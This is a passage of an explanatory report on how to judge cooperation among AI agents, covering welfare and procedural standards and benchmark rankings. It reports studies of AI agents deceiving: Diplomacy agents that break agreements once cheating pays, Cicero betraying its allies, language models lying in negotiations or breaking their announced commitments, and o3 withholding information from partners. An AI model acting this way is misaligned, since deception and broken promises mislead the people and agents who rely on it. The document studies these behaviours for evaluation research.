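Counting only the principals' welfare is enough when the agents' choices affect nobody else, as when two colleagues' assistants arrange a meeting. It isn't enough when the principals are sellers, because their profits come from customers. If we instead counted everyone the agents affect, cooperation would mean much the same as good conduct, and a seller that secretly undercut its cartel would be the cooperative one. Harmful cooperation would also be a contradiction in terms, so we couldn't ask when cooperation does harm,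 which Dafoe and colleagues consider an important open question. They gave Cooperative AI a precise scope to avoid this kind of vagueness.

The objection is a good reason not to define cooperation by its effects on everyone, but it doesn't justify ignoring outsiders. An evaluator can report that the two sellers cooperated successfully, gaining £2.8, and also that their customers lost £9.7, which is why a regulator should stop them. Training agents on the sellers' gain alone would teach them to form cartels.

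A rule against any loss to outsiders would be too strict. Suppose two delivery firms share their vans, which raises their profits by £5 and saves their customers £8, while a third firm loses £4 of business. The net gain is £9, yet the rule would block the deal. It would also block most ordinary competition, since a firm that improves its product usually takes customers from its rivals.

How much an outsider loses also depends on the baseline. The cartel's customers lose £9.7 compared with a market where the sellers choose their quantities independently. If the sellers would otherwise have undercut each other until the price reached zero, the customers would have gained £50 instead of £12.5, so the cartel costs them £37.5. An evaluator should therefore state which outsiders the figures include and what would have happened to them without the agents' cooperation. This takes little extra work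 for a pricing agent, because a developer who simulates how many units customers will buy at each price already has most of the information needed to calculate the customers' losses.

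## Does it matter how the agreement was reached and kept?

A complete record of what everyone gained and lost, including customers, still leaves out how the agents reached their agreement. Suppose an item is worth £40 to a seller and £60 to a buyer. In one negotiation, both reveal these values and settle on £50. In another, the buyer insists on £45 until the seller invents a rival bidder, and then they settle on £50. Each side gains £10 in both cases, so any standard based only on payoffs must rate the two deals equally.

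A procedural standard applies to how the parties reached or kept an agreement rather than to its outcome. It may require them to tell the truth, keep their promises, bargain without coercion, or give everyone affected a say.

Someone who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to prefer the honest seller. The lie happened to produce an even split, but a seller that invents rival bidders might get £59 from the next buyer. On this view, honesty matters only as a sign of what an agent will do later. Others think the seller wronged the buyer by lying, whatever the price.

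### Procedures that make a result fair

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, we can say what a fair result is without referring to the procedure, and some procedure guarantees that result. For example, when two people share a cake, each should get half, and having one person cut the cake and take the last piece ensures this. In imperfect procedural justice, there is also an independent standard, but no procedure always meets it. Criminal trials are an example, since they should convict the guilty and nobody else but sometimes fail to. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of money among the gamblers is fair as long as nobody cheated.

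If an even split of the £20 is right, honesty makes the right result more likely, as rules of evidence do in a trial. In the concert game, where respectable principles support both concerts, a shared coin toss is more like a bet, because if both friends agreed to it, neither can complain about the concert it picks.

Rawls adds that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. If agent 1 goes to Bach without tossing a coin, it can't defend this by saying that a fair coin might have landed that way. So an evaluator who sees both friends at the Bach concert would have to find out whether anyone tossed a coin.

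Choosing the toss isn't neutral, because a utilitarian would still prefer to go to Bach every time. The toss settles the dispute only if the friends accept it as the way to decide.

### Threats and offers

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, such as a robber's "your money or your life", while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept, such as an employer's promise to pay for work. Telling the two apart requires a baseline for judging whether the person would be worse or better off. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick used the normal and morally expected course of events. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most later work has also explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes.

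What normally happens can differ from what is morally expected. In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. A proposal can also leave people worse off than usual without being a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices, which only makes his offer to customers less attractive than before.

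Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) distinguishes threats from offers using a moral baseline, which depends on what the recipient has a right to. Suppose a supplier's agent tells a factory's agent that deliveries will stop on Friday unless the factory pays another £5,000. Without the parts, the factory would lose £20,000. This is a threat if the supplier has promised to deliver until December, but an offer to go on supplying at a higher price if the contract has already run out. When nobody enforces contracts, the payoffs are the same in both cases, so Nash's theory of threats treats them alike. An AI agent would need to know the contract's terms, as well as the payoffs, to tell whether it was being coerced.

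Sometimes no contract or law settles what each party is entitled to, as when two robots want the same charger. People who disagree about entitlements will then also disagree about who coerced whom. Wertheimer's view allows for some of this disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he considers several baselines useful and thinks the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

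A standard that forbade every threat would also forbid much useful cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from another party through threats or force, but they point out that punishment often sustains cooperation. People who sign a contract accept a penalty for breaking it. By Wertheimer's baseline, enforcing that penalty takes nothing the other party has a right to keep. A reasonable procedural standard would therefore count threats used to extract an agreement against it, but not penalties the parties freely accepted.

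### Diplomacy agents that break agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies how punishment affects promise-keeping in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and the rules let them break any agreement.

Kramár and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, and gave them two ways to make agreements about the next turn. In one, a pair agreed to peace if both proposed it. In the other, agents proposed exact moves for both sides, and a pair had a deal if both chose the same proposal. To judge a proposal, an agent simulated the next turn with and without it and looked for a high Nash product.

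| Agent | What it does after agreeing | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps the agreement | Up to 2.49 times as often as agents that can't communicate |
| Conditional Deviator | Expects its partner to keep the agreement and makes whatever move is then best for itself | Two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps the agreement, but turns against any agent that breaks one with it | More often than Conditional Deviators, if most players are Sanctioning Agents |
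| Learned Deviator | Keeps agreements until breaking one pays well and the others are too weak to retaliate | 1.0 to 1.7% more often than Sanctioning Agents |

After a betrayal, a Sanctioning Agent chose moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the betrayer's chance. A milder agent refused to negotiate with the betrayer for the rest of the game. Both responses reduced the gains from cheating, but sanctioning reduced them more.

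The Learned Deviator faced six Sanctioning Agents, and its two thresholds for when to cheat were tuned to win as often as possible. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. In the peace version, when it cheated, it waited until turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, while an average player wins one in seven.

An evaluator who counted kept promises would rate the Learned Deviator as almost perfectly trustworthy, yet it keeps its word only while cheating isn't to its advantage. To detect this, the evaluator has to test the agent in situations where it can cheat without being punished. Language models also need such tests. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral and tempting versions of 1,532 tasks and finds that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict make deception more common, even in models that rarely deceive otherwise.

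A developer's description of an agent cannot replace testing. In 2022, Meta described Cicero, its Diplomacy program that negotiated in ordinary language, as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) examined records of Cicero's games and found that it betrayed its allies once they no longer helped it win.

### Do language models keep their word?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six games. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

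This rate differs from an ordinary rate of broken promises because the researchers assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their own outcome. Some of the broken announcements also helped everyone. In one game, a bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go. Suppose three out of five have said they will go, so each would get −5. If one of them stays at home instead, that player gets 0 and the other two get 10 each. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time on average when they could gain like this without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

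Shi and colleagues could detect a broken promise just by comparing an announcement with an action. But they needed a welfare measure for each game to decide whether breaking the promise harmed the group, and they acknowledge that another measure could put some cases in a different category.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models interacted in groups of five over ten rounds. Each model wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then acted. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each gets 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. But a diner always gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

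| Group | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-4-Maverick agents | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6 and four GPT-5.2 agents, by the fourth round | 0% | 2.00 |

The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. The mixed group at first promised to order the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but soon began announcing the expensive dish truthfully. Trust within the mixed group rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although the group's payoffs never improved. The mixed group therefore ranks first on honesty, but the Llama group ranks first on every outcome standard that compares these average payoffs.

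The Llama agents did badly with other models. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would. When it was grouped with four Claude agents, which ordered the expensive dish anyway, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude acted against 62% of its announcements in one game and none in another. When agents broke their word most often, their private plans usually described the deviation. But the prompt asked each agent to write down both what it would announce and what it would do, so this doesn't show that they would plan to deceive without such a prompt.

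*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent could never keep because of how its developer deployed it. For example, an assistant that can't start a conversation might promise to send a reminder tomorrow. The assistant may not mean to deceive anyone, but the person relying on the reminder is still let down. A test of promise-keeping should therefore check whether the agent knows what it can do.

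### Does lying pay?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer and seller exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. Another model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (being helpful even against their own interest), with 2 meaning that they withheld information without lying.

When only one side knew both sides' price limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning it usually misled its partner. It got only 28 to 42% of the gains, although in theory the better-informed side should do better. Its misleading claims weren't convincing enough to move the price.

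Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit as either buyer or seller. After training, it got better prices, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. With one training method, the seller pushed the average price above what the item was worth to the buyer. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains.

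A developer who looked only at the trained seller's profits would have seen an improvement. The fall in honesty was a useful warning, because those profits came at other agents' expense. Lying may also bring a small gain without such training. In the negotiations of *PieArena* (2026), a model that lied more than its counterpart tended to get a larger share, by about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. This correlation doesn't prove that the lies caused the gain.

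### Rules that everyone affected could accept

Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that the right rules are those people could agree to live by. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, such as assistant, instead of maximising people's combined preferences. It argues that the people with a stake in how the AI behaves should negotiate those norms, which they could agree on even while disagreeing about values.

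Asking all those people before every decision would be far too slow. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems estimate what the parties would agree to, using shortcuts that balance accuracy against effort. An AI might follow an established rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones.

Suppose 30 agents are queuing for a booking system, and the last to arrive has a question that takes ten seconds. To estimate whether the others would let it go first, it can consider whether they would accept a rule that lets any agent with such a short question go first. Each agent would lose ten seconds whenever another used the rule, but could save an hour when it had a short question. They would probably accept this rule but reject one that let any agent in a hurry go first, because every agent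 could claim to be in a hurry.

Estimating agreement is harder when the parties want different rules. In the concert game, a simulation using the Nash rule would predict that the friends agree to toss a fair coin, while one using the egalitarian rule would predict that they agree on Stravinsky. Whoever writes the simulation therefore still has to choose between these standards.

A simulated agreement also lacks the authority of a real one. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's theory on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Estimates of what people would agree to are therefore more useful for finding rules that hardly anyone would reject, such as a ban on making up rival bidders, than for choosing between reasonable compromises.

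People need to take part in important compromises themselves. In October 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a summary of discussions about using AI in public decision-making. Participants warned against treating deliberation as a survey of fixed preferences, because people may change their opinions as they learn from each other. A simulation based on what people wanted beforehand would miss these changes. The participants suggested that AI tools could help people with different views talk constructively, but that biases in the tools could influence the decisions. They recommended starting with low-stakes uses.

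### Good conduct with bad results

The members of a cartel may join freely, be honest with each other and keep their promises. Their agreement then passes every procedural test except whether customers had a say in it. An agent that truthfully announces a threat and then carries it out passes the tests of honesty and promise-keeping, and fails only the test for coercion. An agent that never promises anything can't break a promise, so it gets a perfect score for promise-keeping without cooperating.

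Honest parties may also fight if nothing binds them to their promises. Full disclosure can also hurt the agent who discloses, as it did the honest seller in the earlier trading game. A sensible standard would therefore forbid lies but let agents keep their price limits private, even though some trades would be missed.

Defenders of procedural standards can reply that conduct is easier to observe than welfare, and that people with different values can agree on how to judge it. This reply is most convincing for promises, because an evaluator can compare an agreement with what an agent did without knowing either side's payoffs, and a utilitarian and an egalitarian would usually reach the same verdict. It is weaker for honesty, because an evaluator can't detect a lie about how much an item is worth to an agent without knowing its true value to that agent. It is weakest for coercion and for giving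 people a say, because the evaluator must decide what each party is entitled to in the first case and who is affected in the second.

### Research on trust and enforcement

If procedure matters, there is more reason to research ways of making honesty easier to verify. Dafoe and colleagues suggest trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can confirm what an agent has observed. They think such tools may help honest agents more than deceptive ones. They also ask whether joint commitments, such as contracts, promote cooperation more than unilateral ones, which can just as easily be threats.

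Agents from different developers also need to understand promises in the same way. The Llama agent lost out because it relied on announcements that the other models didn't treat as binding. Developers could agree on a format that marks a statement as a commitment and test whether their agents respect it.

Agents also need a reason to keep punishing those who break agreements. Kramár and colleagues found that punishing others puts the agents that do it at a disadvantage, so they might stop if they went on learning. A reputation system could spread the burden, because an agent that cheated one partner would lose deals with others, but it would need protection against agents that falsely accuse their rivals.

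## Do the standards rank AI agents differently in experiments?

Developers would have little need to choose between standards if the same agents did best by all of them. Since 2017, some researchers have tested whether they do by scoring the same agents in several ways.

### How benchmarks keep score

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat and colleagues trained agents to gather apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. An agent could also tag another with a beam that temporarily removed the tagged agent from the game. Perolat and colleagues measured the group's performance in four ways. Here *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s total reward, *n* is the number of agents and *T* is the number of time steps.

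| Measure | How to calculate it | Standard it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Σ*R*ᵢ / *T* | Sum of payoffs |
| Equality | 1 − the Gini coefficient of the rewards | Low inequality |
| Sustainability | Average time step at which agents collect rewards | None directly, but a low value warns that the apples ran out early |
| Peace | (*nT* − time steps that agents spend tagged out) / *T* | Conflict avoidance |

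These measures can move in opposite directions. If one agent tags its rivals, peace falls, but the total may rise because, with fewer agents picking apples, more grow back.

Melting Pot, a collection of test games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, puts the tested agents with partners they didn't train with. It scores the tested agents only on their own average reward. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, a tested agent would score 5 by defecting against a partner that always cooperates, and only 3 by cooperating. Against partners that punish defectors, cooperating could score higher. The ranking therefore depends on which partners the designers chose. The Concordia contest described earlier also put agents among unfamiliar partners, but it scored them by whether the population played cooperative strategies.

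*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi and colleagues, 2023) uses the Nash product. It changes the rules of Diplomacy so that players earn points each year for the supply centres they hold beyond their number of military units, so keeping an army reduces a player's points. A group's score is the seventh root of the product of the seven players' points. If six players finish with 20 points each and the seventh with none, the group scores 0, less than a group in which everyone finishes with 1. Mukobi and colleagues found that the best language models reached high welfare together but were easy to exploit. A group scores highest if nobody keeps an army, but a player without one is defenceless against an aggressor.

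### When the total and equality disagree

Wei, Ogura and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a game called Cleanup in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2022). Apples grow in an orchard only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. Picking an apple earns 1 point and cleaning earns nothing.

They compared four kinds of agent. One maximised its own reward, and another maximised the pair's average reward. A third lost utility whenever the two agents' rewards differed. The fourth combined concern for its partner with concern for equality by maximising

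*u* = (0.3*a*^*ρ* + 0.7*b*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *a* is its own future reward and *b* is its partner's. When *ρ* is 1, this is a weighted sum. As *ρ* approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and for very large negative values it becomes the smaller of the two rewards. A developer can therefore move between three of the welfare functions in this report by changing one number. Wei and colleagues say that an agent with *ρ* = 0 ignores inequality, but in their formula that is true at *ρ* = 1. They used 0.2 in Cleanup, which is close to the product.

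| What the agents were trained for | Total reward per step | Equality | Shared labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for unequal rewards | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| The combined formula | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Shared labour is 1 if both agents clean equally often and 0 if one does all the cleaning. Wei and colleagues also scale equality so that it is 0 when one agent gets everything. Perolat's formula would give two agents a score of 0.5 in that case, so readers can't compare equality scores across the two papers without converting them.

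The first two rows swap ranks depending on the standard. Agents trained for the average reward got a higher total than selfish agents, but divided it much less equally. Because there are only two agents, we can use the total and the equality score to estimate each agent's payoff. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the agents trained for the average got about 175 and 5 points, while the selfish agents got about 100 and 20. The sum is higher for the agents trained for the average, but the smallest payoff and the product are both higher for the selfish agents. Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the gaps in total and equality are both large compared with the variation between runs, so the reversal isn't just noise.

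However, it wouldn't affect a developer's choice among the four, because both the richer and the poorer agent using the combined formula did better than their counterparts in every other pair, with about 191 and 119 points. Their average was even higher than that of the agents trained to maximize the average, so the reversal in Cleanup comes partly from those agents' failure to learn their own objective. Similarly, a language model trained on a product of welfare scores beat one trained on the sum.

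The third row is harder to place. Its total has a reported standard deviation of 0.60, far larger than any gap between the methods.

Shared labour does not measure how well off the agents are. In all ten runs with each of the first two kinds of agent, one agent cleaned and the other picked nearly all the apples. Sharing the cleaning worked better here, since each cleaning action was followed by about 1.03 points of reward, compared with 0.64 for the agents trained for the average. But in a game that rewards specialisation, both agents might prefer that one do all the cleaning in return for half the apples, and that arrangement would score 0 for shared labour.

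In a second game, Harvest, agents have to avoid picking apples so fast that none grow back. The selfish agents scored highest on equality, at 0.99, but their total was only 0.49 points per step. Agents using the combined formula scored 0.96 on equality and had a total of 0.72 per step. The two selfish agents therefore earned about 247 and 243 points, compared with 374 and 346 for the two using the combined formula. Ranking by equality puts the selfish pair first even though both of its members are far worse off. Wei and colleagues trained each method only once in Harvest, so the small difference in equality may be noise.

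### Equal because both defect

Equality can be even less informative in the prisoner's dilemma. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had copies of the same language model play each other for ten rounds. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.4. A lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0.

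Agents that choose the same action always get the same payoff. The gap between their average payoffs is therefore

|share of rounds in which agent 1 exploits agent 2 − share in which agent 2 exploits agent 1|

The payoff gap is 0 for two agents that always cooperate, two that always defect, and two that take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 0.5. Almost a third of the 12,000 pairs had no gap. Equality was high among pairs with very low or very high total payoffs, and lower in between, where one agent exploited the other more often.

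Han and colleagues conclude that inequality within a pair reflects a failure to coordinate rather than a preference about how to distribute payoffs. Total payoff closely followed how often both agents cooperated. If equality and total payoff ranked these agents differently, the difference could come from pairs that defected together, so it wouldn't show that some models value fairness and others value efficiency.

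### Helping others and finishing the work

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses five measures that separate helping from succeeding. Ten copies of a model play 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. Agents can ask for what they need and send what they have. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps its copy of the information. Every agent has instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits finishes 204 tasks. The table gives every measure except the number of messages per finished task.

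| Model | Tasks finished | Gini coefficient | Requests answered truthfully | Feasible tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 0.035 | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 0.078 | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 0.075 | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 0.110 | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 0.133 | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 0.217 | 65.9% | 67.9% |
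| o3 | 34.4 | 0.206 | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 0.443 | 77.0% | 11.0% |

The third column of figures can exceed 100% because it includes information that agents sent without being asked.

Ranking the models by total or by equality gives nearly the same order. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini swap places, as do Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3, but both differences in the Gini coefficient are well within the margins of error. The two rankings are likely to agree in this game because every agent gets the same number of random tasks and no agent gains by withholding information.

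Ranking the models by requests answered changes the order much more. GPT-4.1-mini rises from last to fourth, while GPT-5-mini falls from fifth to last. On these figures, GPT-4.1-mini seems helpful but incompetent, since it submitted only 11% of the tasks it could have finished. GPT-5-mini seems competent but unhelpful.

However, an appendix reports different response rates for the same 20-round setup, with GPT-4.1-mini answering 15.8% of requests and GPT-5-mini answering 55.4%. In the appendix's figures, the eight models rank in the same order for requests answered as for tasks finished. The two tables probably use different definitions, because the appendix's figures for submitting feasible tasks are the total divided by 200. Until the discrepancy is explained, the largest reversal in the main table can't support any conclusion about the models.

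Yadav and colleagues also tried to separate cooperation from competence by automating one side of the exchange. In one version, the program sent every request and the models decided whether to respond. In the other, the program answered every request and the models decided what to ask for and when to submit. These are the results for four models, as percentages of the 204 tasks:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Responses automated |
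|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash finishes fewer tasks than o3-mini in the ordinary game, but five times as many as o3-mini when the program makes the requests. This reversal is too large to be noise. Yadav and colleagues take it as evidence that o3-mini withholds information and that Gemini-2.5-Flash is willing to help but bad at making requests.

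With automatic requests, o3-mini's output fell by two-thirds from the ordinary game, and it submitted only 61% of its feasible tasks, down from 95%. If only unwillingness to help held it back, automatic requests shouldn't have made it do worse. They may have distracted it from its own work, so this version doesn't test willingness alone, and the evidence against o3-mini is weaker than it looks.

The evidence that o3 withheld information is better. Explicit withholding, bargaining or self-priority appeared in 39% of the private notes o3 wrote before acting, compared with 0.1% of o3-mini's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Paying senders $1,000 per piece, a tenth of what a task earns, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. An evaluator who saw only the original total of 34 tasks couldn't have told whether o3 needed a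 better incentive or better skills.

### Combining measures into one score

Some researchers avoid having several rankings by adding their measures together. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested sets of written rules, which they call constitutions, on six copies of one language model. Two teams of three gather materials for separate building projects over 40 turns, and can also attack or steal. Every ten turns, the game eliminates whichever agent has contributed least. The score is

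max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict)

Productivity is how much of the projects the teams complete, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict is a scaled count of aggressive actions.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
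| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by automated search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

On productivity, which counts only finished work, the constitution that led the agents to kill each other scores close to the one that told them to be harmless.

Only the two middle constitutions, Claude's and the helpful, harmless and honest rules, change order between the separate measures. Claude's rules produced more but also led to some aggression, so an evaluator who put conflict avoidance first would prefer the helpful, harmless and honest rules. In a weighted score, conflict would need to count more than 2.3 times as much as productivity to reverse their order. Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights without Claude's constitution, and the order of the other three never changed. Including Claude's would have made no difference, because they never gave conflict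 more than three-quarters of productivity's weight.

The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each measure. Under Claude's rules, 0.6% of the agents' actions were aggressive, but the conflict measure converts this to 9%. If the formula used the raw percentage, the weight on conflict would have to be about 35 times the weight on productivity to change the ranking.

Survival rates don't distinguish the last three constitutions. The game always eliminates four of the six agents, so the highest possible rate is 33%, and all three constitutions reach it and score 0.1. Kumar and colleagues describe this part of the score as protecting the worst-off, in the spirit of Rawls, but a survival rate is an average over the group, and the game's rules determine how many agents die even when nobody attacks.

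The floor at zero also hides differences. Without it, the sabotage constitution would score about −0.07, and one that caused the same destruction but produced nothing would score −0.2. Both score 0 with the floor, which makes it a poor design for measuring how bad the worst conflicts are.

The constitution found by automated search is first or tied for first on every measure in the table, as expected, since the search selected for this score. Its agents spent 0.9% of their actions on messages and other social acts, compared with 62% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. Its most important rule is to deliver materials immediately. A procedural standard that gave credit for consulting others might rank it last, even though much of the talk under the other rules wasted turns.

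### When the units or instructions change the ranking

Changing the test can reorder the agents even if the evaluator keeps to one measure. Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty in their prisoner's dilemma by the same number, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change a rational agent's preferences (see the discussion of utility scales), so it shouldn't change what the agent does, but all five models in the main experiment changed how often they cooperated.

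Grok 4.20 changed the most. It cooperated in 27% of its decisions with the smallest penalties, less than any other model, and in 91% when the original penalties were doubled, more than any other. Each figure comes from 200 games, with a margin of error of only a few percentage points. Qwen3 fell from second place to last between the same two penalty levels, but its cooperation rate dropped by only five points. Much of its fall in rank is due to Grok overtaking it and to small differences between closely matched models.

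The effect also depended on the language of the prompt, although flaws in the prompts make the languages hard to compare. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the models to maximise their reward.

Some apparently uncooperative behaviour may come from misunderstanding. In one experiment, models played suspects under interrogation, and each was told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 cooperated with its partner 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that it may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators. Its low score would then be due more to the ambiguous story than to its disposition towards its partner. With the two smallest sets of penalties, all five models cooperated less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish, which nobody has yet explained.

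Instructions changed the ranking in the information-sharing game too, and by more than switching from total output to equality did. Yadav and colleagues added three short rules telling agents to ask for what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks. With these rules, DeepSeek-R1 went from 94 tasks to 166, which moved it from fourth place to level with Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-5-mini doubled its output and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.

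### What researchers would need to publish

Few studies report enough to rank the same agents by all the main standards, usually because they give only averages for the whole group. Suppose three agents get payoffs of (2, 5, 5) in one test and (3, 3, 6) in another. Both tests have a total of 12 and a Gini coefficient of 1/6, but the smallest payoff and the product of the payoffs are higher in the second. We could reconstruct individual payoffs in Cleanup only because there were two agents. With ten agents, as in the information-sharing game, we can't work out the worst-off agent's payoff from the total and the Gini coefficient.

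Researchers could solve this by publishing every agent's payoff in every run, which their software already records. Han and colleagues have released the transcripts and results of all their games, so anyone can calculate the sum, the smallest payoff or the product for each pair. Bargaining solutions also require each agent's fallback, and conflict standards require a log of attacks and threats, including threats that the other side gave in to. Procedural standards require the agents' messages and promises as well as their actions. In tests with unfamiliar partners, such as Melting Pot and Concordia, the partners' payoffs matter as much as those of the tested agents.

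The four studies described in detail here were unlikely to show the standards ranking agents differently. In all four, the agents played copies of themselves or partners trained by the same method, and none of the games let two agents insist on different but equally defensible agreements. More data from the same games would not fill this gap. By contrast, when language models allocated tasks to others, the designers had made efficiency and equality conflict, and simple rules built for one did badly at the other.

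A better test would have agents from several developers play both roles in a lopsided bargaining game, such as the concert game, with several payoff multipliers. One agent might get the largest total by insisting on Bach, while another might get the highest minimum by insisting on Stravinsky. Switching roles would show whether each agent was following a principle or just insisting on the concert it preferred.
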